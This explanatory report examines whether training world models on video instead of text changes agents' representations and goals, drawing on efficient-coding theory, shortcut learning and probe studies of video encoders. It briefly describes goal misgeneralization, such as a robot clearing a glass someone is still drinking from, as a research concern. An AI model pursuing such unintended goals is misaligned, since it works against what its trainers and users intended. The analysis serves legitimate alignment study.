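# Whether learning world models from video changes the representations and goals of AI agents

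## Learning from text and learning from video

A world model is the part of an AI system that predicts what happens next, based on the current situation and, if the system can act, an action it might take. The large language models behind chatbots learned mostly from text. In 2025 and 2026, a growing number of companies and laboratories began to train models on video and recordings from robots, mainly because they want machines that can handle objects in places nobody has prepared for them. Does a system that learned from video represent the world, especially cause and effect and people, differently from one that learned from text? And does it pursue different goals? Showing that the representations differ would not settle whether the goals do.

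The idea of a world model is much older than the current boom. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), traces it to an early design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose controller had an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. In 2018 David Ha and Schmidhuber showed that a neural network could learn such a model without labels, and that an agent could then practise entirely inside the model's simulations. Specialists in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by scoring their behaviour, often still use the term narrowly, to mean a learned rule that gives the next state from the current state and action, plus a rule that predicts the score. Elsewhere the term now covers many kinds of general-purpose simulator, but people disagree about which ones count. In *Critiques of World Models*, Xing, Deng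 and colleagues (2025) would exclude OpenAI's video generator Sora, because it produces one fixed clip and gives no way to ask what would have happened under another action. The wider sense suits the question about video better, since a model trained only on video may still learn to make predictions that an agent can use later.

### A robot clearing the table

*Cosmos 3* (2026), NVIDIA's technical report on a family of models, uses the example of a home robot that has to clean a dining table after dinner. Suppose the table holds some plates and a half-full glass near the edge, and one person is still sitting there.

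The robot's cameras deliver far more numbers than it can use. A neural network condenses them into a shorter list, which is its *representation* of the scene. The representation may include the position of the glass and leave out the grain of the wood. The *world model* takes this representation and a possible action, such as tugging the tablecloth, and predicts the next state, in which the glass tips over. Xing and colleagues write this model as a probability distribution p(s′ | s, a) over next states s′, given the state s and the action a. The *policy*, p(a | s), is the rule the robot uses to turn what it perceives into actions.

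The *reward* is the score that trainers use to make some behaviour more likely, such as one point for every dish that reaches the dishwasher. A *goal* is the outcome the robot competently steers toward in new situations, which may differ from what the trainers meant the reward to encourage. If nobody lingered at the table during training, a robot that learned to empty the table would have earned the same points as one that learned to put away what people have finished with. But when someone is still drinking, only the first robot takes the glass. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which the agent keeps its skill but uses it for an outcome its trainers did not intend.

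Xing and colleagues also write down how an agent with a world model would plan. Leaving out the discount on later rewards and the estimate of what lies beyond the planning horizon, it picks the sequence of actions with the highest value of

Σ (over imagined futures) p(future | present, actions) × r(g, future)

where p is the world model and r(g, future) is the reward that a future earns under goal g. The world model and the goal sit in different factors. A more accurate p lets the robot foresee that the glass will tip, but only r determines whether tipping counts against the plan. So, on paper at least, better training data could change the predictions and leave the goal exactly where it was.

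The separation is incomplete, however, because the robot has no direct access to the true state of the room and has to compute r from its own representation. If that representation doesn't encode whether the person is still drinking, no reward computed from it can depend on that. The agent's goal g is also given in the formula. In practice, trainers supply rewards, examples and instructions, and the goal is whatever disposition training produces, so researchers have to measure it.

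### Three things to predict

Language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a sequence. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training lowers the penalty −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), which is large when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. After "the glass slid off the edge and", it should favour "fell" or "shattered". Such a model learns about glasses only from what people chose to write down.

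*Pixel prediction* trains a model to reproduce future or hidden parts of the image. Many current video models do this by removing noise. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) blends a clean frame z₀ with random noise ε to get (1 − t)ε + t·z₀, with t drawn at random between 0 and 1. The model is trained to predict the difference z₀ − ε, with squared error as the penalty. It can then start from pure noise and work in small steps toward a plausible next frame. Developers usually run this process on compressed video. *Cosmos 3*, for example, shrinks the video fourfold in time and 32-fold along each side of the picture. But a decoder can turn the compressed version back into an image, so the model still has to account for the wood grain along with the glass.

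In *latent prediction*, the model predicts its own compressed code of the future or hidden part of the video. An encoder h turns the present frame o into a code h(o), a predictor f predicts the next code (using the action a, where there is one), and the penalty is the distance between f(h(o), a) and h(o′), the code of the actual next frame. This penalty doesn't require the code to keep the wood grain. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, is the best-known advocate of latent prediction, and Meta's V-JEPA models use it. Xing and colleagues prefer to keep a penalty tied to the observed data. The theory of efficient coding addresses which details survive under each objective. It holds that a system with limited capacity spends it on the features that matter most for its inputs and task.

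Researchers also disagree about a more basic question, which is whether text or video is the more useful data. LeCun and those who share his view point out that a four-year-old has taken in slightly more bytes through the eyes than there are in all the text used to train a modern language model. Tong and colleagues call text a lossy compression of reality that misses much of the physics, geometry and causality. Xing and colleagues agree that text is a compression but think this is its strength, because video is highly redundant and language has concepts such as justice, motivation and regret that no camera can record directly. They note that text-trained models write software and solve olympiad mathematics, while models trained on vision and motion alone have mostly done navigation and manipulation. Developers built the vision and motion models for those tasks, however, which weakens the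 comparison. Both camps still make the testable prediction that video should help most with understanding how things move, and text with understanding what people think and owe one another.

### Watching and acting

Passive video is footage the learner only watches, with no record of the actions taken. Embodied data comes from an acting body or robot, and includes its actions or at least its own viewpoint. Passive video is far more plentiful. The open dataset *LAION-BVD* (2026) holds 13 million hours of it, while *OpenWAM* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a robot-control project at Stanford, had a little over 10,000 hours of robot video to train on.

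Embodied data adds a record of the intervention. For a person wearing a camera, *Cosmos 3* stores how the head and wrists moved and where the fingertips were. For a robot, it stores how the camera and the end of the arm moved and how far the gripper was open. Both fit one format, so a human hand and a robot gripper can serve as examples of the same kind of action. When a glass falls in a passive clip, the learner has to guess whether someone pushed it, and the clip never shows what would have happened if they hadn't.

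That gap may matter less for practical skill than one would expect. Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026), the video company's announcement of a robot model, compares a model that learned from web video with one that learned from footage of robots under human remote control. After further training on the robot task, they placed objects with average errors of 16.1 and 16.0 centimetres, a difference well within the noise, though both errors are large for a task such as setting a glass on a table. Tong and colleagues found something similar for navigation, where a model must predict what a robot will see after a given movement. Adding general video to the navigation recordings improved the resulting plans more than adding further navigation recordings did. With the total amount of training held fixed, performance levelled off once navigation recordings made up about 1% of the data. Passive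 video evidently supplies a good deal of predictive skill. Neither experiment compared the models' internal representations or examined the robots' goals.

### From data to representation to goal

If training on video does change what agents pursue, the most natural explanation is that the data shape the agents' representations, which in turn shape their goals. Each of these two effects needs its own evidence.

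The clean way to test whether video changes a model's representations is to train two models of the same design and size with the same amount of computation, giving one a larger share of video. A researcher then fits a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression that tries to predict some fact from a model's internal representation, such as whether a glass is about to tip. If the probe works better on the model that saw more video, that is weak evidence that video changed the representation, because a model may not use all the information it represents. The evidence is stronger if altering that part of the representation also changes what the model predicts or does. The claim fails if the two representations turn out alike, or if the difference disappears when both models start from the same initial weights.

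To test whether different representations lead to different goals, both models need the same robot training and the same reward, followed by a situation where different goals would lead to different actions, such as the person with the unfinished glass. If both robots move competently but one takes the glass and the other leaves it, and this repeats across many such scenes, the pretraining has changed the goal. If both take it, the reward has overridden whatever they had learned about drinking. A robot knocking the glass over is evidence about its skill, but very little evidence about its goal.

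Learning from video could easily change a robot's representations without changing its goals. The robot might model liquids and people's reaching movements very well and still clear the glass, because its training rewarded putting dishes in the dishwasher. Video could also shape its goals more directly. Footage of people clearing tables records what they are trying to do as well as how plates move, so a robot that imitates it could pick up human aims even if its representations differ little from a text-trained model's. How developers turn a video model into an agent therefore matters as much as the video.

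### Who trains on video, and how much text is in the mix

LeCun left Meta in 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs in Paris. He wants a world model to let an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions", according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). The same article quotes Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who also has a start-up in the field, calling "world model" one of the "most overloaded terms in AI today". The variety of products supports her point. Li's company, World Labs, describes its model in *Atlas* (2026) as a tool for generating imagined scenes, reconstructing real ones and simulating spaces for robotics, while other firms build adaptive video games.

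Robot makers are turning to video because robot demonstrations are scarce. Runway argues that no practical amount of remote-controlled demonstration will cover the unusual situations that arise in a real household, while people upload more footage of everyday life each day than any robot laboratory could record. Embo (2026), a start-up that announced a $110 million funding round in November, plans to pretrain a single model from scratch on internet video, train it further on the experience of its humanoid robots, and then use reinforcement learning, with practice in imagined scenarios.

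Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) presents a world-action model, a robot model that predicts future video and the actions that go with it. The model completes 42.2% of tasks on RoboLab-120, a simulated benchmark. The strongest open vision-language-action model, a type that builds on image-and-text training and predicts actions without the video, completes 28.0%. The gap cannot be attributed to video alone, because the world-action model has 7 billion parameters, compared with 3.3 billion for the other model, and the two differ in many other ways.

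Almost all of these systems learn partly from text. Video makes up most of the training data for *Cosmos 3*, yet its two released models start from the weights of Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model. Each model has one half that reasons and another that generates video and actions. Under 5% of the 22 million examples used to pretrain the reasoning half contain video, though the share rises to about 50% in later fine-tuning. At run time, the generating half reads from the reasoning half, but the reasoning half doesn't read from the generating half. Researchers who probe such a model for what it learned from video will get different results depending on which half they probe.

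The other systems use text at different stages. World Labs trained Atlas from scratch on text, images, video and 3D data together. Runway's robot takes typed commands. Black Forest Labs lists video, images and audio as its pretraining data, but tests the resulting model with a frontier reasoning model doing the planning. This pairing yields up to 54% more successes per dollar. By its own description, Embo comes closest to learning from video alone, but it has not yet published results.

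This makes comparing one video model with one language model almost useless. Tong and colleagues warn that when developers start from a pretrained language model, nobody can tell what came from the new training and what was already in the weights. They trained their own models from scratch, one on 520 billion tokens of text and others on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of visual material. Adding raw video slightly improved the prediction of ordinary web text, with a small loss on a less familiar collection of notes. But their default models received every frame through SigLIP 2, an image encoder trained with the help of language, so language had shaped the input before training began. They also tried raw pixels and encoders trained on images alone, so a language-free version is feasible.

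The proportions matter too. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) compares 70:30 and 90:10 mixtures of text and image–text sequences, using still images. The 70:30 mixture gives better visual understanding but preserves less language ability. For the table-clearing robot, then, the useful comparison is between a text-heavy mixture and a video-heavy one, with the same starting weights, image encoder and reward.

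## Predicting what a video-trained model will represent

A comparison between a text-heavy and a video-heavy model is more informative if researchers predict the result first, because researchers who look for differences between two large networks will nearly always find some. Efficient coding is the best-developed theory for making such predictions. According to this theory, a representation has limited capacity, and the share a feature gets depends on how much the feature varies in the input and how serious errors about it are.

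### From Barlow to a budget of bits

*Imitation learning based on an intrinsic motivation mechanism for efficient coding* credits the idea to the psychologist Fred Attneave and the neuroscientist Horace Barlow, who noticed how repetitive sensory signals are. Neighbouring points in an image usually have similar brightness, so if a nerve transmitted every point separately, most of its signal would be redundant. In 1961, Barlow proposed that sensory systems exploit this redundancy to encode the world efficiently.

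Some of the best evidence comes from H1, a motion-sensitive neuron in the fly's brain that researchers can record for days. *Efficient representation as a design principle for neural coding and computation* (Bialek, de Ruyter van Steveninck and Tishby, 2007) reviews about a decade of this work. The neuron's pulses carry information about the scene at a rate within a factor of two of the theoretical maximum, and the efficiency rises when the images resemble what a fly sees in nature. When experimenters change the range of speeds in the scene, the neuron rescales its response by the factor that transmits the most information.

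*Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (Passi, Robinson and Bonner, 2026) extends the principle from early vision to a deep network. Each of the network's 11 layers compresses its input onto the directions in which natural images vary most, without labels or a task. After the network had processed 10,000 images, the researchers showed people clusters of pictures that activated one of its channels strongly or weakly, and asked which clusters matched. People chose correctly 87% of the time, compared with 68% for an untrained network and 96% for one trained on a million labelled images. Compression alone evidently produces many features that people recognise.

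To predict anything specific, the theory needs numbers. Rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression, supplies them. Call the input X, the code Z, and the best reconstruction from that code X̂. The problem is to

minimise I(X; Z) while keeping the average of d(X, X̂) at or below D.

The mutual information I(X; Z) is the number of bits the code keeps about the input. The function d gives the penalty for each error, and D is the largest average penalty allowed. Fixing the number of bits and minimising the average penalty gives the same set of best codes.

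Sims (2018), in *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception*, applied this to people. If people perceive as well as a limited channel allows, their tendency to confuse two stimuli should fall exponentially with the penalty for confusing them. Data from experiments on taste, colour, loudness, musical timbre and touch fit that curve almost exactly. However, Sims estimated the penalties from the same confusions, so the fit alone is weaker evidence than it looks. An experiment in which people identified the loudness of tones for money is more convincing. When overestimates cost them more than underestimates, the penalties Sims inferred were also lopsided, which didn't happen when the payoffs were symmetrical. The same curve also appears in JPEG image compression, where the penalties can be read directly from the algorithm.

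### Three bits for a dinner table

Take the robot that clears the dinner table, and suppose its video varies in only three ways, each independent of the others. Camera motion has variance 16, the position of an object on the table has variance 4, and the direction of a diner's gaze has variance 0.25. These numbers are invented. If each quantity follows a bell curve and the penalty is the squared error, the best code gives each one

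R = max(0, ½ log₂(variance/θ)) bits,

where θ is the squared error left in every quantity that the code includes. With θ = 1, camera motion gets 2 bits, object position gets 1 and gaze gets 0.

The formula follows because each bit cuts a variable's remaining squared error to a quarter, so the next bit should go wherever the most error remains. The first bit goes to camera motion and cuts its error from 16 to 4. This equals the object's error, and one more bit for each brings both down to 1. A fourth bit would remove 0.75 of error if used for the camera, but less than 0.2 if used for gaze. The three-bit code therefore contains nothing about gaze, although the diner's eyes are in plain view.

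Now suppose that errors about gaze count 16 times as much, while the scene and the 3-bit budget stay the same. Gaze then gets bits as if its variance were 4, the same as the object's. The value of θ rises to about 1.59, and the camera gets about 1.67 bits, the object 0.67 and gaze 0.67. The squared error in gaze falls from 0.25 to about 0.10, while the squared errors in camera and object each rise from 1 to about 1.59 because they get fewer bits.

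The same three bits can go to quite different places:

| Which errors count | Camera motion | Object position | Gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gaze 16 times as much | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Gaze 16 times as much, camera not at all | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Object position only | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Equal weights roughly describe a model that learns from video by predicting pixels. Almost every pixel changes when the camera swings, and very few change when a diner glances at the glass. Text is closer to the third row. People who describe a dinner hardly ever record how a camera moved, but they might well write that the diner was still eyeing her wine, and a model that misses this will do worse at predicting the next sentence. The last row fits a robot that is rewarded only for putting plates in the right slot. These matches are loose, because nobody has measured the weights and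 switching from video to text also changes how much each quantity varies in the data. But they show how training on text, video or a task could each produce a different code for the same dinner.

Embodied data also changes how the bits are allocated. A robot's record of its own movements already shows how its camera moved, so its model doesn't need to use any bits on that. With equal weights, the three bits then divide into 2.5 for the object and 0.5 for the diner's gaze. The model of the passive clip had no bits left for the diner, although neither model gives people any special importance. A robot can also choose where to look, which changes the variances.

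### Keeping information about the future

Bialek and colleagues object that efficient coding, in its simple form, values every bit equally. A fly surely has more use for some bits than for others. Their remedy begins with the observation that an action always takes effect later than the perception that prompted it. So the only information that can help an organism is information about the future, though all it has to build with is information about the past. The best internal code Z is then the one that maximises

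I(Z; future) − λ I(Z; past),

where λ is the price of each bit kept about the past. The saving can be very large. As a recording gets longer, its raw information grows in proportion to its length, while the information it holds about the future grows more slowly. Bialek and colleagues conjecture that organisms which make the best use of their resources also sit at this optimum, but they have not proved it.

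In a video of a dinner table, a code built for prediction should drop random camera shake, which has a large variance but doesn't help predict what happens next. Gaze moves few pixels, but the code should represent it because people often look at a glass before they reach for it, which makes gaze a good predictor of where the hand will go.

Latent prediction, in which a model predicts its own code of the next frame, comes closer to this principle than pixel prediction does. Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, tested the difference in a small experiment where each observation consisted of 102 numbers. Two formed a signal that moved by exactly the agent's action, and the other 100 were fresh random noise at every step. An encoder trained only to reconstruct the observation recovered the signal only when its code was nearly as large as the observation.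 The rate-distortion formula implies this result, since all 102 numbers have about the same variance and reconstruction error therefore doesn't distinguish the signal from the noise.

Scardecchia and Yang trained a second encoder only to tell the true next code from false ones. Its code kept the signal but discarded nearly everything else, so it was almost useless for rebuilding the observation. The encoder's errors on the signal and the next code were about a hundred times smaller than with reconstruction training. Training on both objectives together, with a code of 100 numbers, gave reconstructions almost as good as training on reconstruction alone, and nearly 50 times less error in predicting the next code.

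They then turned to real footage of robot arms handling objects. Training the codes to be predictable improved the resulting video models, but adding an objective of predicting future pixels barely helped. Their full recipe, which also lets the decoder see an earlier frame, cut image errors by 15 to 24% over long horizons and in unfamiliar scenes. So a developer doesn't have to choose between a code that predicts well and one that can be decoded into an image, and general claims about "video models" don't account for this. For still images, *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) similarly reports that methods which match codes stay robust as noise grows.

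However, a feature can be important to a task and still be unpredictable. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) tested such a case. The agent saw images of 12 by 12 pixels, with a patch in one corner that took one of two states at random at each step. It earned a reward only when its action matched the patch. A linear probe could read the patch's state with only 51% accuracy, about chance, from a model trained by latent prediction, but with 100% accuracy from one trained by reconstruction. Enlarging the latent-prediction code from 16 numbers to 1,024 raised the accuracy only to 56%, so the code's size can't have been the cause. As Pendharkar made the patch more predictable, latent prediction began to retain it.

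Adding rewards to the training fixed the problem. The probe reached 100%, and it passed 75% even when only one step in fifty had a reward label. Pendharkar used tiny artificial environments to show that the failure can happen, but not how often it happens in natural video. A household robot's model might similarly fail to represent a diner's flick of the hand meaning "leave that", which is brief and hard to predict but determines what the robot should do.

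### Learning the common things first

Large networks may not have the shortage of bits that the argument has assumed so far, since they can memorise millions of examples of random noise. *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning* (Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to expect efficient codes anyway. Gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small corrections, learns common and high-variance features first, and training usually ends before it has learned the others equally well.

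Benjamin and colleagues studied networks trained to classify photographs. Like people, these networks are more sensitive to small changes in near-horizontal and near-vertical lines than in diagonal ones. Horizontal and vertical lines are also the most common in photographs. When the researchers rotated every training image by 45 degrees, the networks lost sensitivity to horizontals and verticals and gained it for diagonals. The reversal was partial because the networks' design also favours horizontals and verticals. When the researchers shifted the hues of the training images, the networks' colour sensitivity shifted correspondingly.

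The mathematics is clearest for a linear network that learns to reproduce its input and has enough capacity to do so perfectly. With unlimited training it would, but the weight on each component of the input grows at a rate proportional to that component's standard deviation. In the dinner example, the standard deviations are 4, 2 and 0.5, so the network would learn camera motion eight times as fast as gaze. If training stops at any finite point, the network will be more sensitive to camera motion than to gaze, even though it has the capacity to represent both fully.

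Training on a task changes the order in which a network learns features, but the bias toward high-variance features remains. The speed of learning then depends on both a feature's variance and how well it correlates with the right answer, and a linear network never learns a feature that is unrelated to the answer, however common it is. Benjamin and colleagues caution that the exact results hold only for linear networks. For nonlinear networks, nobody can yet list precisely which features are learned first.

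Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, see the same tendency as a problem for pixel training. They filtered small photographs before training a classifier to name the object in each one. Accuracy was 45% with the components that explain 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with the low-variance components, which explain only 20%. Networks trained by reconstruction learned the useful low-variance components last, long after their reconstructions had begun to look convincing. The conflict was much weaker in images without backgrounds, but household video usually has backgrounds.

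How well a pixel-trained model represents gaze should depend on how long it has trained, so finding no trace of gaze halfway through training is weak evidence that the finished model will lack it.

### Cheap features and misleading ones

A feature can be easy to encode but unreliable. Suppose most training clips of finished meals come from a kitchen with blue tiles. A model could then use the tiles to predict that a meal is finished, and it would fail in any other kitchen. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut.

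Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, work out when a network will take one. They assume that learning behaves like compression, so that a network settles on the model p with the lowest total of

L(p) + N × (excess bits per example).

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and N is the number of training examples. The excess bits measure how much worse the model predicts each example than a perfect model would. Suppose the tile rule takes 100 bits to describe and adds 0.5 excess bits per clip, while a rule about food and posture takes 1,000 bits and adds 0.1. The tile rule needs fewer total bits up to 2,250 clips, after which the food and posture rule needs fewer.

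Marty and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits. The networks had to classify each digit as below or above five, but its colour also tended to match the answer. With little data the networks relied on colour, and with more they switched to shape. In a second set-up, the competing cue was a small watermark that predicted the answer very well but required the network to memorise many patterns. The networks relied on shape until they had enough data for the watermark's accuracy to outweigh the memorising it required, then switched to the watermark. Across all the variants, the dataset sizes at which the theory predicted a switch had a correlation of 0.976 with those at which the networks switched.

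More data can therefore remove one shortcut and lead a model to learn another. This is a problem for video, because developers have enormous amounts of it and it is full of incidental cues such as channel logos, lens distortions and compression traces. Such cues may already matter in still images, since *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) finds that general-purpose vision models pick up JPEG traces too faint for people to notice. However, the theory of Marty and colleagues assumes that each candidate model uses a separate set of features. Real networks mix features, and even in the digit experiments they moved gradually from one to the next.

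The order in which a model learns features also affects what it represents. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyzes a small network trained to detect when exactly one of two conditions holds. It proves that if the data also contain a simpler cue that usually gives the right answer, gradient descent learns the cue first, and the network then fails to learn the real rule in an amount of training that would have been enough without the cue.

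Dittrich and Kinne (2025) are more hopeful in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*. They argue that a shortcut incurs an "exception tax": the model needs extra bits each time conditions change and the shortcut fails. In a sufficiently varied world, the features that hold up everywhere therefore take fewer bits overall. Those features match real causes only under further conditions, including that the data contain many interventions. Dittrich and Kinne propose experiments but do not report any, so the point at which stable features overtake shortcuts remains a prediction. If they are right, the variety of the footage will matter more than its length. Footage of a thousand kitchens in which people and robots move things should do more to reduce the model's reliance on the blue tiles than footage of one kitchen filmed for a thousand times as long.

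Marty and colleagues suggest that once pretraining has taught a model a complicated feature, using that feature in a later task adds little description length. A robot that had learned to recognise drinking from video would need fewer examples to take drinking into account. If goals also have description lengths, pretraining may affect which goal an agent learns in the same way.

### When reward sets the budget

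An obvious error measure for an agent is the reward it loses by misperceiving something. Zeyu Fang and Chris Sims make this case for people in *Humans learn generalizable representations through efficient coding* (Nature Communications, 2025). They model people as seeking reward with the simplest representation that suffices. In two experiments on how people apply what they have learned to new situations, models with this preference for simplicity generalised about as well as the participants, while conventional reinforcement-learning models generalised less well.

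A related experiment illustrates how ignoring irrelevant features leaves less to learn. *Value signals guide abstraction during learning* compares two models of how people learn which response to a visual pattern earns a reward. A learner that tracks all three features of the pattern, each with two possible values, has eight situations to learn about. If it discovers that one feature is irrelevant, it has only four, and it can apply what it learned to a new pattern that differs from a familiar one only in that feature. The table-clearing robot could likewise ignore the colour of the plates. It could also ignore the diner, if reward never depended on whether anyone was still eating.

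Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, built the idea into an artificial agent. Their agent maximises reward while keeping the information it takes from its observations under a fixed number of bits. In practice the method adds a term to the reward at each step,

reward + λ[log m(z′ | z, a) − log φ(z′ | s′)],

where φ is the encoder that turns the new observation s′ into a code z′, and m is a small world model that predicts z′ from the previous code z and action a. The agent pays for the bits it takes in and gets a refund for those it had already predicted. It can therefore save in two ways, by predicting better or by staying in situations that are easy to predict.

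On a simulated walking task with a limit of 0.3 bits per observation, this agent scored 3,562. The best alternative under the same limit scored 1,978, and the more standard compression methods scored around 530. The agent also performed better when the researchers withheld observations, made the simulated body heavier or reduced the friction. However, agents limited to very few bits often receive less reward on the task they trained for.

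The driving experiments bear more directly on how representations affect behaviour. The agents were rewarded for driving quickly without colliding. Those on a tight information budget overtook fewer cars and followed at a greater distance. Overtaking requires precise information about where the other cars are, and the agents used more bits whenever another car was within 15 metres. An agent could avoid needing those bits by staying more than 30 metres back.

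These agents acted cautiously because doing so let them use fewer bits of information, although an observer might conclude that they valued safety. Eysenbach and colleagues put a penalty for using information into the reward, so this isn't a case of representations changing goals by themselves. A home robot trained this way might avoid tables where people are still sitting, because people are hard to predict. This could look like politeness, but the robot would stop doing it as soon as it could use more bits.

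### How much the theory can predict

Efficient coding predicts very little until someone chooses an error measure. In the dinner example, one change of weights raised the information allocated to gaze from zero to two-thirds of a bit, and someone with enough freedom to choose the weights could explain almost any code after the fact. Sims avoided this problem by using payoffs that the experimenters set. For a video model, the natural substitute is the training loss, which its developers specified before training began.

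Knowing the loss is not enough to predict what a model will represent, because the coordinates in which variance is measured also matter. Balestriero and LeCun found that the directions in which pixels vary most are poor for recognising objects, while Passi and colleagues built recognisable features by keeping directions of high variance. The two results are compatible because Passi and colleagues measured variance after filters had turned the pixels into edges, and then again at each layer. When they compressed only the last layer, people's accuracy at matching the resulting pictures fell to 60%.

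What a model learns also depends on the mask, the choice of which parts of the input to hide during training. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable*, ran 151 training runs in which models had to predict hidden parts of images or video. Before training, they scored each mask by how much large-scale content could not be recovered by simple interpolation. With latent prediction, hiding four solid blocks of an image during training led to 64.3% accuracy in naming image contents, compared with 40.3% for thin strips of the same total area. A model can fill in a thin strip from its edges without recognising anything. In video, hiding whole frames worked worst, since the neighbouring frames contain most of the missing information. The choice of mask changed accuracy by 25 points under latent prediction but only 7 under pixel prediction. The account failed on a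 third kind of data, but for images and video it makes a falsifiable prediction before training, as a theory of representation should.

The other weak point is that the argument assumes limited capacity. If the dinner code has 30 bits instead of 3, gaze gets about 8.3 of them with equal weights and about 9.7 when gaze errors count 16 times as much. Either way, the code records where the diner is looking far more precisely than any robot needs, so the weights hardly matter. If large video models also have ample capacity, a probe may find nearly everything in them, and the differences will be in how easily later training can use each feature. The results on learning order and on unpredictable features still apply, because neither depends on limited capacity.

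Researchers could therefore make several predictions about the table-clearing robot before training it. Early in training, a probe should recover gaze less accurately from a pixel-prediction model than from a latent-prediction model, provided the diners in the footage look at things before reaching for them. Longer training should narrow this gap, and altering the footage so that gaze no longer predicts the hand's movement should remove it. Sharper generated video would not be evidence for or against these predictions, since *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant* (2026) finds that picture quality is an unreliable guide to how much a model's latent representation reveals about actions. If reward depends on an unpredictable gesture, a few reward labels should improve the robot's representation of that gesture more than a lot of extra video would.

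## Comparing the representations of video-trained and text-trained models

Testing those predictions requires two models that differ in their training data and as little else as possible. Very few published comparisons come close to this, so it is important to establish which conclusions the less controlled comparisons can still support.

### Two models that differ only in their data

For the table-clearing robot, a laboratory could train one model on 900 billion tokens of text and 100 billion of video, and another on 500 billion of each. Both models should have the same design, size and amount of computation, and the same two training objectives, such as next-token prediction for text and latent prediction for video. Text-only and video-only models seldom share a training objective, so a difference between them could come mostly from the objectives rather than the data.

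Mixing the data creates a different problem, because with computation fixed, every extra token of video displaces a token of text. The video-heavy model might differ only because it was trained on less text. Training another model on the 500 billion text tokens alone would help separate the effect of adding video from the effect of removing text. Subject matter also needs a control, since people film some subjects, such as kitchens, far more often than others, such as tax law. Training a model on written descriptions of the same footage would keep the events constant and change only the medium. The laboratory should also repeat each run from several random starting points, because networks trained on identical data still develop somewhat different representations.

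Tong and colleagues trained models from scratch with and without video, but their comparison measured how well the models predicted text. Most other researchers download finished models that differ in data, objective, architecture and size all at once. Comparing these models can show that a particular model contains a particular kind of information, or refute the claim that all capable models already represent information in the same way, but it can't show that video caused the difference.

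### What probes recover about actions

To fit a linear probe, a researcher freezes the model, runs a few thousand labelled clips through it and records the code for each, a list of perhaps 1,000 numbers. A regression then finds the weighted sum of those numbers that best predicts the label, such as the angle of a diner's head. The researcher tests the same weights on clips from kitchens that the regression never used. The usual score, R², is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions only as accurate as always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

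A high score shows that the information is present and easy to extract, though the model may never use it. A low score is more ambiguous, because the information may be absent, in another layer, or in a form that no weighted sum can recover.

*What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant* uses a slightly more powerful probe, a small neural network, to compare ten encoders. The probe has to solve an inverse-dynamics problem, which means working out from the encoder's code what a simulated robot arm did. Each action consists of three numbers for movement, three for rotation and one for the gripper. The researchers fitted the probe on ten tasks and tested it on four others. They then trained most of the encoders further to predict the action between two frames, and fitted new probes. These are the R² scores for eight of the ten:

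| Encoder | What it learned from | Before action training | After action training |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Video, by latent prediction | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| VideoMAE | Video, by pixel prediction | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| DIFF | Video of the simulated robot, by pixel prediction | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| LAPA | Robot video, by coding the change between frames | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| SigLIP 2 | Still images with text | 0.05 | 0.17 |
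| Web-DINO | Still images | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| Cosmos-1 tokenizer | Single frames, by reconstruction | −0.36 | −0.29 |
| SDXL VAE | Still images, by reconstruction | −0.55 | −0.41 |

None of the ten encoders learned from text alone, so the study compares video with still images and provides little evidence about language. The encoders differed most clearly on rotation. After action training, the still-image encoders still supported moderately accurate predictions of where the arm had moved, but their scores for predicting how it had turned were negative. The Cosmos-1 tokenizer's training images came from a video collection, but learning to compress frames one at a time evidently did not give it the advantage the other video models had.

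The study's best-controlled experiment tested the effect of action training. The researchers trained copies of each encoder on the same clips, but for some copies they shuffled the actions among moments of the same task. V-JEPA 2 scored 0.86 with the right actions and 0.18 with shuffled ones, VideoMAE scored 0.83 and 0.42, and Web-DINO scored 0.16 and 0.06. The advantage of correct pairing appeared across all 26 held-out tasks. Action labels therefore changed what a probe could recover, far more in the video encoders than in the image encoder.

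The video encoders' lead before any action training is much less reliable. Across all 26 tasks, V-JEPA 2's score fell from 0.45 to −0.01 and VideoMAE's from 0.47 to −0.19. Web-DINO's fell to −1.43, so the video encoders were still ahead, but they were no better than guessing the average. The gap also nearly closed in CALVIN, another simulator, where image encoders with action training scored about 0.8 and V-JEPA 2 scored 0.86. CALVIN has only four fixed tabletops, so a single frame may be a good guide to what the arm is doing.

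The choice of layer also affects the result. Before action training, V-JEPA 2's score peaked at 0.52 about two-thirds of the way through its 24 blocks, then dropped to 0.39 near the end, so a researcher who probed only the late blocks would underestimate what the model represents.

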